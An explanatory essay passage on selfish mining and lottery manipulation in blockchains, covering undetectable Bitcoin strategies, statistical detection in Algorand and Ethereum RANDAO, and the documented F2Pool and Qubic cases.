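This is more than α exactly when δ > 1 − α, so a miner with 40% of the power must win more than 60% of its conflicts to gain. Each conflict orphans one block. If 40% of the orphans are the miner's own, its share of the remaining blocks stays at 40%. Its share rises only if fewer than 40% of the orphans are its own.

The formula also gives the profit of ordinary selfish mining. The 40% miner who loses all ties still wins 80% of its conflicts, which occur at 42% of heights, so its share is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.42, or about 48.4%.

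The undetectable gains are much smaller. In the warm-up δ is 1, so the miner's share is α + αβ. With β at 1%, this is 40.4% instead of 40%. At 144 blocks a day and 3.125 bitcoins a block, the miner earns 1.8 bitcoins a day on top of its fair share of 180. With β at 0.1%, it earns 0.18 extra. A miner who caused conflicts at 40% of heights would have 56% of the chain, but observers wouldn't attribute that many conflicts to ordinary network delay.

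### When the miner loses every tie

Losing ties makes some blocks too valuable to withhold. Suppose the miner is hiding a block when a rival publishes one at the same height. If the miner then finds the next block, it can win the conflict by publishing immediately, but waiting to create another conflict could lose both blocks. Bahrani and Weinberg call this second block pivotal, and their miner always publishes it at once. The miner uses only its other blocks, which they call safe, to create conflicts.

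P_h must now be the probability that the miner makes the first block at height h and the block is safe. If the miner has just hidden one contested block, it must find the next two blocks, which has probability α², or 16% for a miner with 40% of the power. With β at 1%, the miner labels such a block contested with probability 0.01/0.16, or 6.25%. P_h never falls below α², so β can be as high as α². Multiplying P_h by β/P_h still gives β for every history, so the conflicts are again independent.

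The threshold follows from the chance of winning a conflict. If β is small, the miner rarely has more than one hidden block. It loses that block only if the others find both of the next two, which has probability (1 − α)². It therefore wins about 1 − (1 − α)² of its conflicts, and it needs to win more than 1 − α. This requires

(1 − α)² < α

which holds when α is greater than (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. The theorem states that a miner with at least this much of the computing power has undetectable strategies that are strictly profitable, with β as close to zero as it likes. The threshold is sufficient, and Bahrani and Weinberg did not prove that a smaller miner must fail. If they allow a large rise in conflicts, their own strategy becomes profitable at about 35.9%, because the miner wins every conflict that belongs to a run of two or more. But that takes conflicts at about 13% of heights.

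With β at 1%, a 40% miner's share rises to at least 40.04%, and the increase is worth about 0.2 bitcoins a day. Raising β to its maximum of 16% brings the share to at least 41.6%, but the miner could blame the resulting conflicts on delay only if blocks took more than a minute and a half to arrive.

The result is harder to prove for a network that already has some delay. The miner can't prevent natural conflicts, and just after one its next block is pivotal, so it can't deliberately cause another. To keep the overall pattern independent, it has to cause more conflicts in other situations that look the same from outside. It therefore calculates its label probabilities from the public sequence of contested and uncontested heights and ignores what it privately knows about them. The fair share also depends on the delay. *Recovering pre-2015 Bitcoin stale blocks from merged-mined chains* (2026)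 cites a calculation that a pool with 1% of the power loses blocks at about twice the rate of one with 30%. Bahrani and Weinberg find that 38.2% of the power is still enough to earn more than the honest reward under delay, at any natural rate of conflicts, although they checked the last inequality numerically.

Foundry's 30% is below this threshold. Models of ordinary selfish mining with stronger attackers have much lower thresholds, some below 10% according to Ghasemi, Ameri and Meybodi (2026). In Sapirshtein and colleagues' model with delay, miners of any size can gain by occasionally deviating. But these results don't require the miner to escape detection, so they don't show that a small miner could use the undetectable strategy.

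### How well anyone knows the delay

The theorem assumes an observer who accepts a slightly slower network as an honest explanation. In the discussion b10c (2026) started in *Two block reorg at height 941880*, the developer Anthony Towns estimates that there is currently about one conflict per thousand blocks. If an observer knew that delay caused exactly this many and a miner doubled the rate, detecting the change by counting orphans would take about 8,000 blocks, or 56 days, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. In that time, a miner with 40% of the hash power who lost all ties would earn roughly one extra bitcoin. If the miner raised the rate by only a tenth, detection would take about 12 years, but the extra income would be less than 0.002 bitcoins a day.

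An observer could also measure the delay directly. *How the interplay between power concentration, competition, and propagation affects the resource efficiency of distributed ledgers* (2024) uses a research group's roughly hourly measurements, going back to July 2015, of how long blocks take to reach 50%, 90% and 99% of the network. If news of a block takes d seconds to arrive, the chance that someone finds a rival block in the meantime is about d/600. One conflict per thousand blocks therefore corresponds to a delay of about 0.6 seconds, and two to 1.2 seconds. If conflicts doubled while the measured delay stayed the same, network delay would no longer be a plausible explanation, even if the conflict rate and the delay each looked normal separately.

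These measurements are incomplete because outsiders can't easily see how long a pool takes to send new work to its members. The records of orphans are incomplete too. Bitcoin's standard software does not pass on a second block at a height where it already has one, so many orphans never travel far. *Introducing the merge mining monitor* (2026) describes more than 2,200 orphaned blocks recovered from the records of other blockchains that share Bitcoin's mining work. Many of these blocks had left no lasting trace on Bitcoin's own network. A contributor to *Propagation Delay and Mining Centralization* says that orphans became much harder to see after Bitcoin adopted a more compact way of sending blocks.

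Honest conflicts also may not be independent. If they were, a rate of one conflict per thousand blocks would produce two in a row about once in a million blocks. Towns estimates from the known cases that two-block forks happen perhaps once every 150,000 blocks, and suggests that delays inside pools may be the reason. A miner who copied Bahrani and Weinberg's model exactly could then have too few double conflicts, though an observer would need decades of data to notice. Clustering among honest conflicts would also make an ordinary selfish miner somewhat harder to detect. Bahrani and Weinberg leave other models of delay to future work. Their miner avoids detection because the network's speed is uncertain. In one kind of stake-based lottery, by contrast, the protocol fixes the odds, and profitable manipulation provably always leaves a statistical trace.

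### Timestamps and live monitoring

Timestamps, which the theorem's observer doesn't see, would make the strategy much harder to hide. In a natural conflict, miners usually create the two blocks within seconds of each other. A strategic miner with 40% of the power has to hold its block until the other 60% find a competing block, which takes about 17 minutes on average. The withheld block would have an old timestamp and lack the transactions users had sent in the meantime.

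The miner could write a later time into the block, and Bitcoin would probably accept it. bitcoin-data's *Bitcoin Block Arrival Time Dataset* notes that these times can be wrong by up to two hours. But the miner has to choose the time before it solves the puzzle, because changing it later would invalidate the solution, and it can't know when a rival will appear. In a sample described by Zawy12, another participant in b10c's discussion, timestamps averaged 20 seconds before the block's arrival, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Even if the miner made the best possible guess, the rival would appear within a given 80-second window only about 8% of the time. The missing transactions are even harder to fake, since the miner can't include a payment that nobody has made yet.

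Bahrani and Weinberg agree that imitating honest timestamps is probably very difficult and perhaps impossible. But they are wary of relying on timestamps, because anyone can write a false time into a block. If suspicious timestamps were enough to damage Bitcoin's price, someone who wanted to damage it could produce them on purpose. Small discrepancies also have innocent causes. *F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026) records a conflict between two blocks from the same pool. The winning block's timestamp was nine seconds later than the other's, probably because one machine was working on a slightly older job.

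A case that b10c raised in March 2026 shows how much live monitoring can reveal. After the pools AntPool and ViaBTC found consecutive blocks, Foundry overtook them with three of its own. One monitoring computer received announcements of AntPool's block from 9,914 others but of Foundry's rival block from only 36. Most of the network received Foundry's first two blocks only after Foundry had found the third. Withholding would produce this pattern, and Zawy12 thought it was probably intentional.

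Then a member of Foundry's pool shared a record of the work the pool had sent out. For about a second, Foundry had told its miners to build on AntPool's block, and then it switched them to its own block at the same height. It did the same with ViaBTC's block. A selfish miner would already have been building on its own hidden block, so this suggests Foundry found its blocks just after its rivals did. b10c also simulated the events on a small test network and found that Foundry's blocks would have spread just as poorly if it had published them at once. Zawy12 still objected that a pool could delay sending out new work on purpose and nobody would be able to tell.

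The most useful evidence in this case came from inside the pool. Bahrani and Weinberg argue that a public pool couldn't hide selfish mining from its members, because it would have to ask them to build on unpublished blocks. A single company that owned all its machines would not have this problem.

Fees provide evidence separate from the pattern of pointers. Schär, Thürkauf and Yermack (2026), in *Unruly by Design*, find in data from 2017 to 2025 that attempts to replace a block are associated with large differences in fees between neighbouring blocks. Delay alone would not explain this correlation, and a miner who contested the most valuable blocks would strengthen it. Bahrani and Weinberg's miner avoids adding to the correlation by ignoring fees, but may forgo a lot of money. For ordinary selfish mining, Bahrani and colleagues find that counting fees as well as block rewards lowers the profitable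 threshold by 22%.

### Whether detection would deter anyone

Observers may be unable to punish a pseudonymous miner, but the usual argument is that a fall in the price of bitcoin would deter it. Users would lose confidence, the price would drop, and the miner would earn more coins that were together worth less than its honest income had been. Bahrani and Weinberg consider this perhaps the best reason to think that selfish mining won't become a problem, and they designed their strategy to get around this deterrent.

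In ordinary selfish mining, a 40% miner who loses all ties raises its income in bitcoins by about 21%, so the price of bitcoin would have to fall by a little over 17%, and stay there, to cancel the gain. A smaller fall might be enough if the miner also owns a lot of bitcoin, or machines that are useful only for mining it. But the miner could also profit from a fall by betting against the currency before starting. Bahrani and Weinberg reply that the market's reaction is hard to predict, and that this uncertainty might still discourage a cautious miner. The few manipulations that researchers have found on other blockchains provide some evidence of how prices really respond.

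The undetectable strategy is far more sensitive to the price because, with conflicts at 1% of heights, the same miner raises its income by only about 0.1%. A price fall of 0.1% would cancel that gain. Bahrani and Weinberg acknowledge that a higher orphan rate might gradually lower the price even if everyone blamed the orphans on the network. The miner would also have to adapt specialised mining hardware to a complicated strategy. Bahrani and Weinberg suggest that such engineering effort alone may have put miners off ordinary selfish mining, which pays much better.

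## Proof-of-stake lotteries and the traces that manipulation leaves

Bitcoin's undetectable selfish miner can hide because nobody knows exactly how many conflicts an honest network would produce. Ethereum, Algorand and many other newer blockchains use proof of stake instead of mining. A lottery picks who adds each block, and each participant's chance of winning is proportional to the coins they hold, called their stake, so the rules fix each participant's fair share.

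The lottery needs random numbers. In Bitcoin they come from the mining puzzle, which participants cannot steer. A proof-of-stake network could take them from an outside source, but whoever ran that source could choose the winners. These networks therefore often generate them from participants' messages, and a participant can influence the result by withholding a message.

### A lottery in which each account draws its own ticket

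Algorand's original design is called cryptographic self-selection. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works when every account holds the same number of coins. Each round has a public random number, called the seed. Each account signs the seed with its secret key and hashes the signature to get a random-looking number between 0 and 1, called its credential. The accounts broadcast their credentials, and the account with the lowest one becomes the leader. The leader decides what goes into the block, and the winning credential becomes the next seed.

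An account has only one valid credential for each seed. Nobody else can compute it before the account broadcasts it, but anyone can check it afterward. So a player can't invent a good credential and can deviate only by withholding one. The network finalizes each block before starting the next, so there are no orphaned blocks.

Withholding a credential never helps a player win the current round, but it can change the next seed. Suppose one player owns ten of 100 equal accounts, and the player's two lowest credentials in some round are 0.004 and 0.007. The player can calculate what would happen next if either one won. If 0.004 became the next seed, the player's best credential in the next round would be 0.02, which beats the other 90 accounts with probability 0.98^90, or 16%. If 0.007 became the seed, the player's best credential would be 0.002, which wins 84% of the time.

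An honest player broadcasts both, and has a 70% chance of winning the current round with 0.004. If someone else wins it, the player still has the usual 10% chance in the next round. The honest player expects 0.84 wins over the two rounds. A player who broadcasts only 0.007 has a 53% chance of winning the current round, but expects 1.02 wins in total.

Earlier work showed that a player of any size can profit from looking one round ahead like this, but the gains are small. Cai and colleagues analyse the strategy for a player who sees everyone else's credentials before choosing. Such a player has a choice of seeds only when it holds at least two credentials that would win. A player with a fraction α of the stake, spread over many small accounts, has this choice with probability α² in a round with a fresh seed. For a player with 10% of the stake, the probability is 1%, and by their formulas the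 player leads about 10.09% of rounds.

### What the onlooker sees

Each round's winning credential is public because it proves who the leader is. The onlooker in Cai and colleagues' model uses only these credentials and doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person. If k coins take part honestly, the winning credential is the lowest of k random numbers and is independent of earlier rounds. The onlooker doesn't know k, because some coin holders may be offline, so the null hypothesis allows any fixed k.

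A player who looks one round ahead disturbs this pattern. When the player withholds its lowest credential, the winning number is higher than it should be, and the next round's winning number tends to be too low. Consecutive winning numbers are therefore negatively correlated. Cai and colleagues also prove that the overall mix of high and low numbers doesn't match honest play for any k.

These traces can be very faint. For the player who leads 10.09% of rounds, the correlation is about −0.0006. A test of that correlation with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power would need about 17 million rounds, or more than six years at Ethereum's pace of 7,200 blocks a day. An onlooker who knew exactly how many coins were online would need only about 300,000 rounds, or six weeks, to notice that the average winning credential was about 0.45% too high.

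### Why a profitable strategy cannot look honest

Some deviations from self-selection are undetectable. A player who never broadcasts looks exactly like one who is offline, but also wins nothing. Cai and colleagues' main theorem is that no undetectable deviation is profitable for a player with less than (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%, of the online stake. This holds even if the player looks any number of rounds ahead and sacrifices some rounds to disguise what happened in others. But the theorem assumes that the player must choose before seeing anyone else's credentials.

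The proof rescales the credentials so that, in an honest group with a fraction s of the online stake, the lowest number exceeds z with probability e^(−sz). Suppose the winning numbers look honest. They must then exceed z with probability e^(−γz), where γ is the stake that appears to be online, measured against a true total of 1. The honest accounts' lowest number exceeds z with probability e^(−(1−α)z). The player chose without seeing it, so the two sides' numbers are independent and their probabilities multiply. The player's own broadcast must therefore exceed z with probability

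e^(−γz) / e^(−(1−α)z) = e^(−(α+γ−1)z)

An honest player with a stake of α + γ − 1 would produce exactly this distribution and lead a fraction (α + γ − 1)/γ of rounds. That fraction is more than α only if γ is greater than 1. So a manipulating player can profit without detection only by imitating an honest player with more stake than it has.

The player might manage this in rounds whose seed it has influenced. But with less than 38.2% of the stake, it regularly loses to honest accounts and must then start again from a seed it had no influence over. In these fresh rounds, it has only the credentials its real stake provides. It can hide good credentials but can't create better ones, so its number exceeds z with probability at least e^(−αz). If a fraction p of rounds are fresh, the probability over all rounds is at least p × e^(−αz). However small p is, this is more than e^(−(α+γ−1)z) once z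 is large enough, so the player has very unlucky rounds too often for the stake it is imitating.

The proof shows that a discrepancy must exist, but not how many rounds an onlooker needs to find it. It rules out undetectable profit only for players with up to 38.2% of the stake. The same threshold appears in Bahrani and Weinberg's Bitcoin theorem, which guarantees that undetectable profit is possible above it. Cai and colleagues note that a player with more than 38.2% of the stake could attack the agreement on blocks directly, which would do far more damage.

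In practice, the number of online coins goes up and down. Suppose the onlooker accepts any fluctuation within a fraction δ of an unknown baseline, and the real online stake also stays within δ of its own baseline. An undetectable strategy can then increase a player's share of rounds led by at most 2δ. If δ is 1%, a player with 10% of the stake can lead at most 12% of rounds while remaining undetectable.

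This limit isn't much help, because it is far above what any strategy can gain. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) report that even a well-connected player with 10% of the stake can lead at most about 10.15% of rounds under self-selection, whether or not anyone could detect the manipulation. For this player, the 2δ limit is tighter than that maximum only if δ is below about 0.075%. If δ is larger, the theorem doesn't show whether the player could gain the full 0.15 percentage points undetected.

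Cai and colleagues also leave open what happens if the player sees other credentials first. A protocol could prevent this by making everyone commit to a credential and put down a deposit before anyone reveals theirs. The theorem covers only Algorand's original design, and Algorand seems to have since changed its rule so that one winning credential sets the seeds for several later rounds.

### Choosing the next proposers on Ethereum

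Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and groups them into epochs of 32 slots. In each slot, one participant, the proposer, may add a block. The network picks the proposers using a running random number called RANDAO. Each proposer who publishes a block also signs the epoch number, and the hash of that signature goes into RANDAO. A proposer has only one valid signature, so it can again only contribute or stay silent, but here staying silent means giving up the block. RANDAO's value at the end of an epoch determines the 32 proposers for the epoch after next.

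Skipping a block is pointless if an honest proposer has a later slot in the same epoch, because that proposer's signature will change RANDAO unpredictably. But a player who owns the last t slots can calculate the result of every combination of publishing and skipping, then choose among 2^t lists of future proposers. With the last two slots, the player can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second or neither, which gives four lists.

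A player with 10% of the stake who owns only the last slot can choose between two possible lists, each of which gives the player 3.2 slots on average. Skipping loses one block, so the player gains from it only if the resulting list gives them at least two more slots than the other. This happens about 26% of the time. The choice gains the player about half a block on average, and the player owns the last slot in one epoch out of ten.

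Alpturer and Weinberg calculated the best possible strategy, which also accounts for later opportunities. A slot at the end of a future epoch is worth more than other slots because it gives the player another choice. For a player with 20% of the stake, owning the last slot is worth an extra 0.9 blocks, and owning the last two is worth an extra 1.66.

Large players can gain more by also removing other people's blocks. *Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, 2025) describes a player who builds a hidden branch around an honest proposer's block near the end of an epoch. If the player has enough votes, the network adopts the hidden branch and discards the honest block, along with its contribution to RANDAO. The table compares the share of slots a player can obtain with each method.

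| Stake | Skipping own blocks | Skipping and removing others' blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |

### Searching for skipped blocks

Everyone can see a skipped block on Ethereum, unlike a credential that an Algorand account withholds. If a player with 10% of the stake followed the simple rule above, it would skip the last slot in about 2.6% of all epochs. In the data that Alpturer and Weinberg examined, proposers missed 0.95% of slots on average, mostly for reasons such as faulty connections. The miss rate for the last slot would rise to about 3.5%. An observer who knew the normal rate could detect the increase with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power after about 200 epochs, which takes less than a day.

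Alpturer and Weinberg compared the miss rates of all 32 slots in an epoch over about 125,000 epochs, or 18 months. Proposers missed the first three slots more often, which Alpturer and Weinberg attribute to proposers having little time to react to their assignments. Two of the later slots also had slightly higher miss rates. But miss rates did not rise significantly at the end of the epoch, where manipulation would show.

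Nagy and colleagues ran a more specific test on data from September 2022 to October 2024. They used public labels to identify the company or service that controlled each proposer, then counted the slots it received two epochs after a miss. A company that skips blocks to get a better list should receive more slots than expected by chance. Lido, the largest staking service, missed at least one of its final slots in 80 epochs and later received 746 slots, compared with 752 expected by chance. Coinbase did so in 71 epochs and received 222 slots, compared with 228 expected.

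They also looked at epochs in which a company published all its final blocks. A manipulator would publish everything only when that produced the best list, so it should do unusually well after these epochs too. The results were again consistent with chance. From the published signatures, Nagy and colleagues could also calculate what skipping would have achieved. In 12,883 epochs, Lido would have done better by skipping at least one block.

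*Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, a blog post by Wahrstätter (2023), describes one of Lido's largest opportunities to manipulate the lottery. Lido's proposers owned the last eight slots of epoch 184869, which gave 256 possible proposer lists. They published all eight blocks and received seven slots two epochs later. If they had skipped four particular blocks, they would have received 16 slots, or 12 after subtracting the four they gave up. However, Lido's roughly 30 independent operators would have had to coordinate to do this.

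Nagy and colleagues also found two cases in which Lido's proposers removed someone else's block near the end of an epoch and later received eight slots instead of seven. Two cases in two years aren't statistically significant, and network delays can also cause a block to drop out of the chain.

### Can a manipulator keep the miss rates level?

Alpturer and Weinberg ask whether any strategy can beat honest play while producing the same miss rate in every slot. The question still appears to be open. When the two returned to RANDAO with a colleague in October 2026, they neither answered it nor listed it as future work.

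Under the simple rule, a player that also skipped earlier slots to hide its manipulation would lose more blocks than it gained. A player with 10% of the stake gains only about two blocks each time it skips the last slot. To make its skip rate the same in every position, it would have to give up a block in each of the other 31. Hiding a more complicated strategy might require giving up fewer blocks.

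In Alpturer and Weinberg's model, honest proposers never miss a block. Real proposers sometimes do, which seems to leave room for a small profit. Suppose an operator with 10% of the stake accidentally misses about 1% of its slots, but takes enough care with the last slot of each epoch that it never misses that one by accident. The operator can then skip the last slot on purpose whenever this would bring at least six extra slots, which happens about 1.1% of the time. Its miss rate is then roughly the same in every position. It deliberately skips about 90 slots a year and gains about 490 blocks, on top of a fair share of about 263,000.

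The miss rates alone would not expose this operator, but it would receive an average of about 7.5 slots after each deliberate skip, compared with the 3.2 expected by chance. Nagy and colleagues' test combines misses with later slots and would probably detect the difference after a handful of skips. The test requires knowing which proposers belong to the operator, so an operator who had never publicly linked their accounts would be much harder to catch.

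### Profits from ordering transactions

These calculations treat every block as equally valuable. Proposers can also earn money by choosing and ordering the transactions in a block, for example to exploit price differences between exchanges. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, recalculate the best strategies with such profits included. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the usual name for them.)

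In one model by Alpturer and colleagues, 40% of the reward from a skipped block passes to the next block, so a player who owns both loses less by skipping the first. In another, a player who proposes at least five blocks in a row gets a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks. The bonus represents the profit from controlling the chain long enough to distort a price that other programs rely on. For a player with 30% of the stake, the best manipulation raises income by 4.8% if all blocks are worth the same, by just over 5% if rewards carry over, and by more than 10% with the bonus. For a player with 10%, the increase is about 1.9% in all three cases. Alpturer and colleagues chose the carry-over rate and the bonus terms as illustrations, and note little sign so far that proposers systematically profit from consecutive blocks.

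Large prizes could make manipulation harder to detect, because a player could wait for a valuable opportunity and skip only a few blocks. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* estimates that a group temporarily controlling 33% of Ethereum's proposers would have a 99.5% chance of getting a particular slot it wanted. A single attack like this would provide very little data for a statistical test.

Wahrstätter expects observers to notice large-scale manipulation and thinks the community might then punish the manipulator. Nagy and colleagues doubt that a decentralised community could easily agree on such a punishment or enforce it. Longer epochs and automatic fines for missed blocks would each reduce the gains without anyone having to identify a culprit. Alpturer and colleagues test a fine that is eight times as high for missing the last slot of an epoch as for missing the eighth from the end,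 and that rises further if the same player misses several slots. They find that a large enough fine makes honest play almost as profitable as any alternative for players with 5% to 10% of the stake. Honest operators would sometimes pay it too, since small ones miss 1–2% of their slots by accident, but most of those misses would happen earlier in the epoch, where the fine is low or zero.

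## Two manipulations found on real blockchains

Researchers have documented two manipulations on blockchains that used mining at the time. The mining pool F2Pool put false timestamps on Ethereum blocks for two years before anyone noticed. The Qubic network withheld blocks on Monero in 2025 and advertised that it was doing so. Researchers who searched Ethereum's staking lottery for manipulation found nothing conclusive.

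### Timestamps one second early

Until September 2022 Ethereum relied on mining, with a new block about every 13 seconds. The software reset the difficulty of the mining puzzle at every block. If the previous block had difficulty D and the new block's timestamp was g seconds later, the new difficulty was normally

D × [1 + (1 − ⌊g/9⌋)/2048]

where ⌊g/9⌋ means g/9 rounded down. A gap of less than 9 seconds raised the difficulty by about 0.05%, a gap of 9 to 17 seconds left it unchanged, and longer gaps lowered it.

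Ethereum miners wrote their own blocks' timestamps. Other computers accepted any time that was later than the previous block's and not too far in the future. When two blocks competed for the same place, the network kept the branch with the greater total difficulty. A miner working 9 seconds after the previous block could therefore write 8 instead. This made the puzzle 0.05% harder, but it let the miner's block beat an honest rival's block found at the same moment. The losing block, called an uncle, earned at most seven-eighths of the usual 2 ether and no transaction fees, so winning was worth at least a quarter of an ether more.

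*Uncle Maker*, by Yaish, Stern and Zohar, reported that F2Pool, then the second-largest Ethereum pool, had been doing this. In an August 2022 tweet reproduced by CryptoSlate, Yaish explained that whenever the true time reached a point where the difficulty should drop, F2Pool wrote a timestamp one second earlier. The pool ended up with fewer uncles and higher profits.

Yaish and colleagues also describe a stronger version that replaces a block other miners have already published. Suppose an honest block has a timestamp 10 seconds after its parent's. Instead of building on it, the attacker spends the next nine seconds looking for a replacement with the same parent and a false timestamp eight seconds after the parent's. If the attacker finds one before anyone extends the honest block, the replacement has the higher difficulty and displaces the honest block. The attempt carries no extra risk,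 because a block on top of the honest one would have been just as hard to find during those nine seconds. The attacker makes as many blocks as before but gets a larger share of the chain. Another miner, known only by an address beginning 0x99, used a more aggressive and effective version of the manipulation than F2Pool did.

### The missing multiples of nine

Yaish and colleagues found that F2Pool had not mined any blocks with a gap divisible by 9. This pattern is visible only across many blocks, because a single block with a gap of 8 seconds looks ordinary. If honest blocks arrive at random every 13 seconds on average, about 7% of gaps should be multiples of 9. The chance that 100 honest blocks include none is about 1 in 2,200. A pool that finds one block in ten mines 100 blocks in under four hours.

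An observer here has a good benchmark, unlike a Bitcoin observer who doesn't know the network's delay. No plausible network problem would remove the gaps of 9 and 18 seconds from one pool's blocks and leave those of 8 and 17. Sorting the gaps by miner would have exposed the manipulation, but apparently nobody thought to do so in the two years the evidence was public. A manipulation can therefore last a long time even when a simple test would reveal it.

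F2Pool could have used a new address for each block, as Bahrani and Weinberg assume a Bitcoin miner would. This would have hidden which pool was responsible, but the manipulation would still have been detectable. If a pool with a tenth of the blocks avoided multiples of nine, the share of multiples of nine among all blocks would drop from about 7.4% to 6.7%. An observer who knew the honest figure could detect the drop in about 7,500 blocks, just over a day's worth, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

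On August 8, 2022, F2Pool's co-founder Chun Wang apparently acknowledged the practice and wrote that the pool respected "the consensus as is", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that chronicles cryptocurrency failures. On this view, a miner may do anything the software accepts. But Ethereum's specification called for a reasonable reading of the clock, even though other computers couldn't check it to the second. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2022-37450* (2022) treats the behaviour as an attack on a flaw in Go Ethereum, a program many Ethereum participants ran.

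### Working out which Monero blocks were Qubic's

Qubic is a blockchain network that directs its miners' machines to outside computing tasks. In August 2025 it launched a campaign on Monero, a currency designed for privacy, and called the campaign a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. Qubic said it sold the Monero it mined to buy back and destroy its own QUBIC tokens and to pay its miners bonuses.

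Monero conceals who receives each mining reward, so its blocks do not reveal who made them. Suhyeon Lee and Hyeongyeong Kim therefore combined several kinds of evidence in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. They collected blocks, including orphans, from their own Monero node and from public nodes. From late September, they also queried Qubic's pool every five seconds to find which block its miners were assigned to build on. Two members of the Monero community who had been monitoring Qubic's network gave them additional records.

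Lee and Kim first identified Qubic's blocks by a distinctive pattern in a spare data field. This pattern picked out 13,000 blocks, and the community's records confirmed 12,989 of them. Those records also contained 782 Qubic blocks that the pattern missed, including 93 orphans that never reached the Monero computers in the study. In total, Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic.

The best check came from Qubic itself, which published its "view keys" after each weekly period. These let anyone see which past rewards had gone to its addresses. A miner trying to hide would keep those keys secret and vary the data field. Observers would still have noticed many more orphaned blocks, including several in a row where Monero normally had only single ones. But they would have struggled to determine who was responsible, how much computing power that miner had, or whether the campaign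 was profitable.

Qubic's timestamps seem to have been roughly accurate. Most of its blocks that competed with rival blocks had timestamps earlier than their rivals' or close to them, but they tended to reach other computers later. Bahrani and Weinberg's observer of Bitcoin never sees this evidence of withholding.

Community members also tried to interfere by rebuilding some of Qubic's hidden blocks from messages on its network and broadcasting them before Qubic meant to. Qubic encrypted the messages, but the observers reported recovering the first key. Qubic later changed its encryption several times and left some transactions out of the block templates it shared, so nobody could rebuild a complete block in time. Lee and Kim cannot tell whether the early broadcasts affected Qubic's rewards.

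### What the campaign earned

To find periods of likely selfish mining, Lee and Kim looked for stretches of at least four hours with two or more orphans in every hour. They joined stretches that were no more than six hours apart. This produced ten periods totalling 430 hours.

Lee and Kim estimated Qubic's computing power from its share of all blocks, including orphans. That share averaged 23.4% over the whole campaign and 28.3% in the ten periods. It approached or passed 50% in a few hours but never reached 51% over a full day or week. Luck alone can produce such hours, since Monero's target is only 30 blocks an hour. They conclude that Qubic never held a lasting majority.

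Qubic also lost nearly all the ties that other miners settled. A selfish miner that loses such ties needs more than a third of the computing power to profit, and Qubic's average share was lower. The table compares Qubic's share of the main chain during the ten periods with what Lee and Kim's models predict for a miner of its size.

| Strategy | Share of the main chain |
|---|---|
| Honest mining | 28.3% |
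| Standard selfish mining | 24.6% |
| More cautious selfish mining | 23.7% |
| Qubic's actual result | 25.8% |

When the cautious miner is three blocks ahead and a rival finds one, it publishes all its hidden blocks instead of continuing to withhold them. Qubic did not consistently follow either this strategy or the textbook one. In three of the ten periods, it mostly published when its lead had shrunk to one block, as in the textbook strategy. In the busiest period, it often published with a lead of two, which avoids the risk of a tie.

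Sometimes Qubic seems simply to have made mistakes. In the first period, it had 35.3% of the computing power and 38.0% of the blocks in the main chain. In the second, it had its largest share of the power, 38.3%, but only 28.0% of the blocks. At six heights in about 95 minutes, it found two blocks with the same parent, so its machines were competing with each other. Lee and Kim suspect that the pool had failed to coordinate its miners.

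These figures leave out a delayed benefit. Orphaned blocks slow the chain, and Monero responds by making the puzzle easier, much sooner than Bitcoin does. Lee and Kim recalculated the difficulty as if the chain had kept its normal pace, and found that the easier puzzle had brought Qubic about 462 extra blocks in the intervals between the ten periods. Qubic still ended up with 11,045 blocks over the periods and intervals together, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining. Lee and Kim also tried 80 combinations of thresholds for selecting the periods, and under all of them Qubic earned less than its fair share during those periods.

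### Miners whose blocks come in runs

Both cases began with a specific trick or suspect, but the test for consecutive blocks in *Twisted by the Pools* requires neither. An honest miner with a constant share h of the computing power finds each block with probability h, regardless of who found the previous one, so it should find both blocks in about h² of all neighbouring pairs. A miner with 20% of the power should have about 40 such pairs in 1,000 blocks. Selfish mining tends to put a miner's blocks next to each other, so it can raise this number even if the miner's total number of blocks looks normal.

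*Twisted by the Pools* reports abnormal runs on Bitcoin, Litecoin, Ethereum, Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. Cai and colleagues note that the study claims to be the first to reveal selfish mining in real cryptocurrencies but concedes that other causes can produce such runs.

One possible cause is a change in the miner's share. Suppose an honest pool has 15% of the power half the time and 25% the other half. Its average share is 20%, but it would mine 42.5 pairs per 1,000 blocks on average, compared with 40 if its share were constant. With a year of Bitcoin blocks, a test that assumed a constant 20% and allowed a 5% false-positive rate would flag this pool about 80% of the time. The error in Foundry's estimated share had a similar effect.

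Miners also learn of their own blocks before anyone else does. On Ethereum, a one-second head start would have raised the chance that a miner with 20% of the computing power found the next block to about 21%, even if the miner withheld no blocks. The effect is much smaller on Bitcoin, where blocks are ten minutes apart.

An excess of runs is therefore weak evidence on its own. Bahrani and Weinberg discuss these results but credit Yaish and colleagues with the first clear evidence of strategic manipulation in practice. The run test would probably have missed F2Pool's manipulation, because a false timestamp helps a block win a race no matter who made the previous block.

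### Whether exposure hurt the coin or the miner

The fear of a price fall can deter miners only if exposing a manipulation causes one. Bahrani and Weinberg called for research on how the discovery affected F2Pool and ether, since the results would show how much a miner gains from being undetectable.

This is hard to study because the report appeared in early August 2022 and Ethereum abandoned mining in mid-September. Any change in ether's price between those dates could just as well reflect expectations about the switch. The switch also ended F2Pool's Ethereum mining business, so nobody can tell whether its miners would eventually have left over the false timestamps. The pool was still finding Bitcoin blocks in 2026.

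For the Qubic case, Lee and Kim give daily Monero prices from August 1 to October 17, 2025. The price ranged from about $236 to $343 and ended at $293, 1.0% below where it started. These prices show no sign of lasting damage, but they swung so widely that a fall of several percent caused by the campaign could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also does not account for movements in the wider cryptocurrency market. Because Qubic publicised its plans, some of the reaction may have come before August 1.

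The QUBIC token fell by 43.2% over the same period. Investors may have been punishing Qubic for the campaign or for its failed takeover, or they may have sold for unrelated reasons. Lee and Kim say that prices alone can't show whether Qubic benefited overall, since the publicity may also have had value. So the two cases don't show whether exposure hurts the coin or the miner.

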